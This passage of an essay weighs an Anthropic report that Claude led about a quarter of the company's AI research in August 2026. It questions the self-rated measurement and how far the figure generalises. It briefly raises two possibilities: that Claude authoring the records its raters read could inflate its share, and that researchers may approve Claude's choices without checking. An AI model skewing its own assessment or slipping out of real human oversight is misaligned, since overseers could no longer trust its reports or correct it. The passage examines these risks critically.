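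The evidence on the speed of adoption that is hardest for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain comes from inside an AI company. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. On Anthropic's own scale, "led" means that Claude leads a piece of work and people supervise it.

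Anthropic measured this itself, using its own models as raters, and nobody outside the company has checked the results. The models might overstate Claude's share of the work, but a constant bias could not explain the rise. If the raters had wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of the work that people led, February's figure would have been at least 10 percent. The bias would have to have grown between February and August, which could have happened if Anthropic changed the rating model or if Claude wrote more of the records the raters read.

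Even if the figure is accurate, it comes from the place where adoption should be fastest. Anthropic makes the tool, its staff know how to use it, software can test much of the work, and no law reserves the decisions for a person. A court or a benefits office has none of these advantages. The figure is therefore evidence that organisations don't always need decades to delegate, but we can infer little from it about how fast a ministry will.

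We also can't tell from it how much authority Anthropic's researchers have kept. They may be examining Claude's choices closely, or they may have learned to approve them without checking. To find out, we would need to know how often they overruled Claude in August and how often they turned out to be right.
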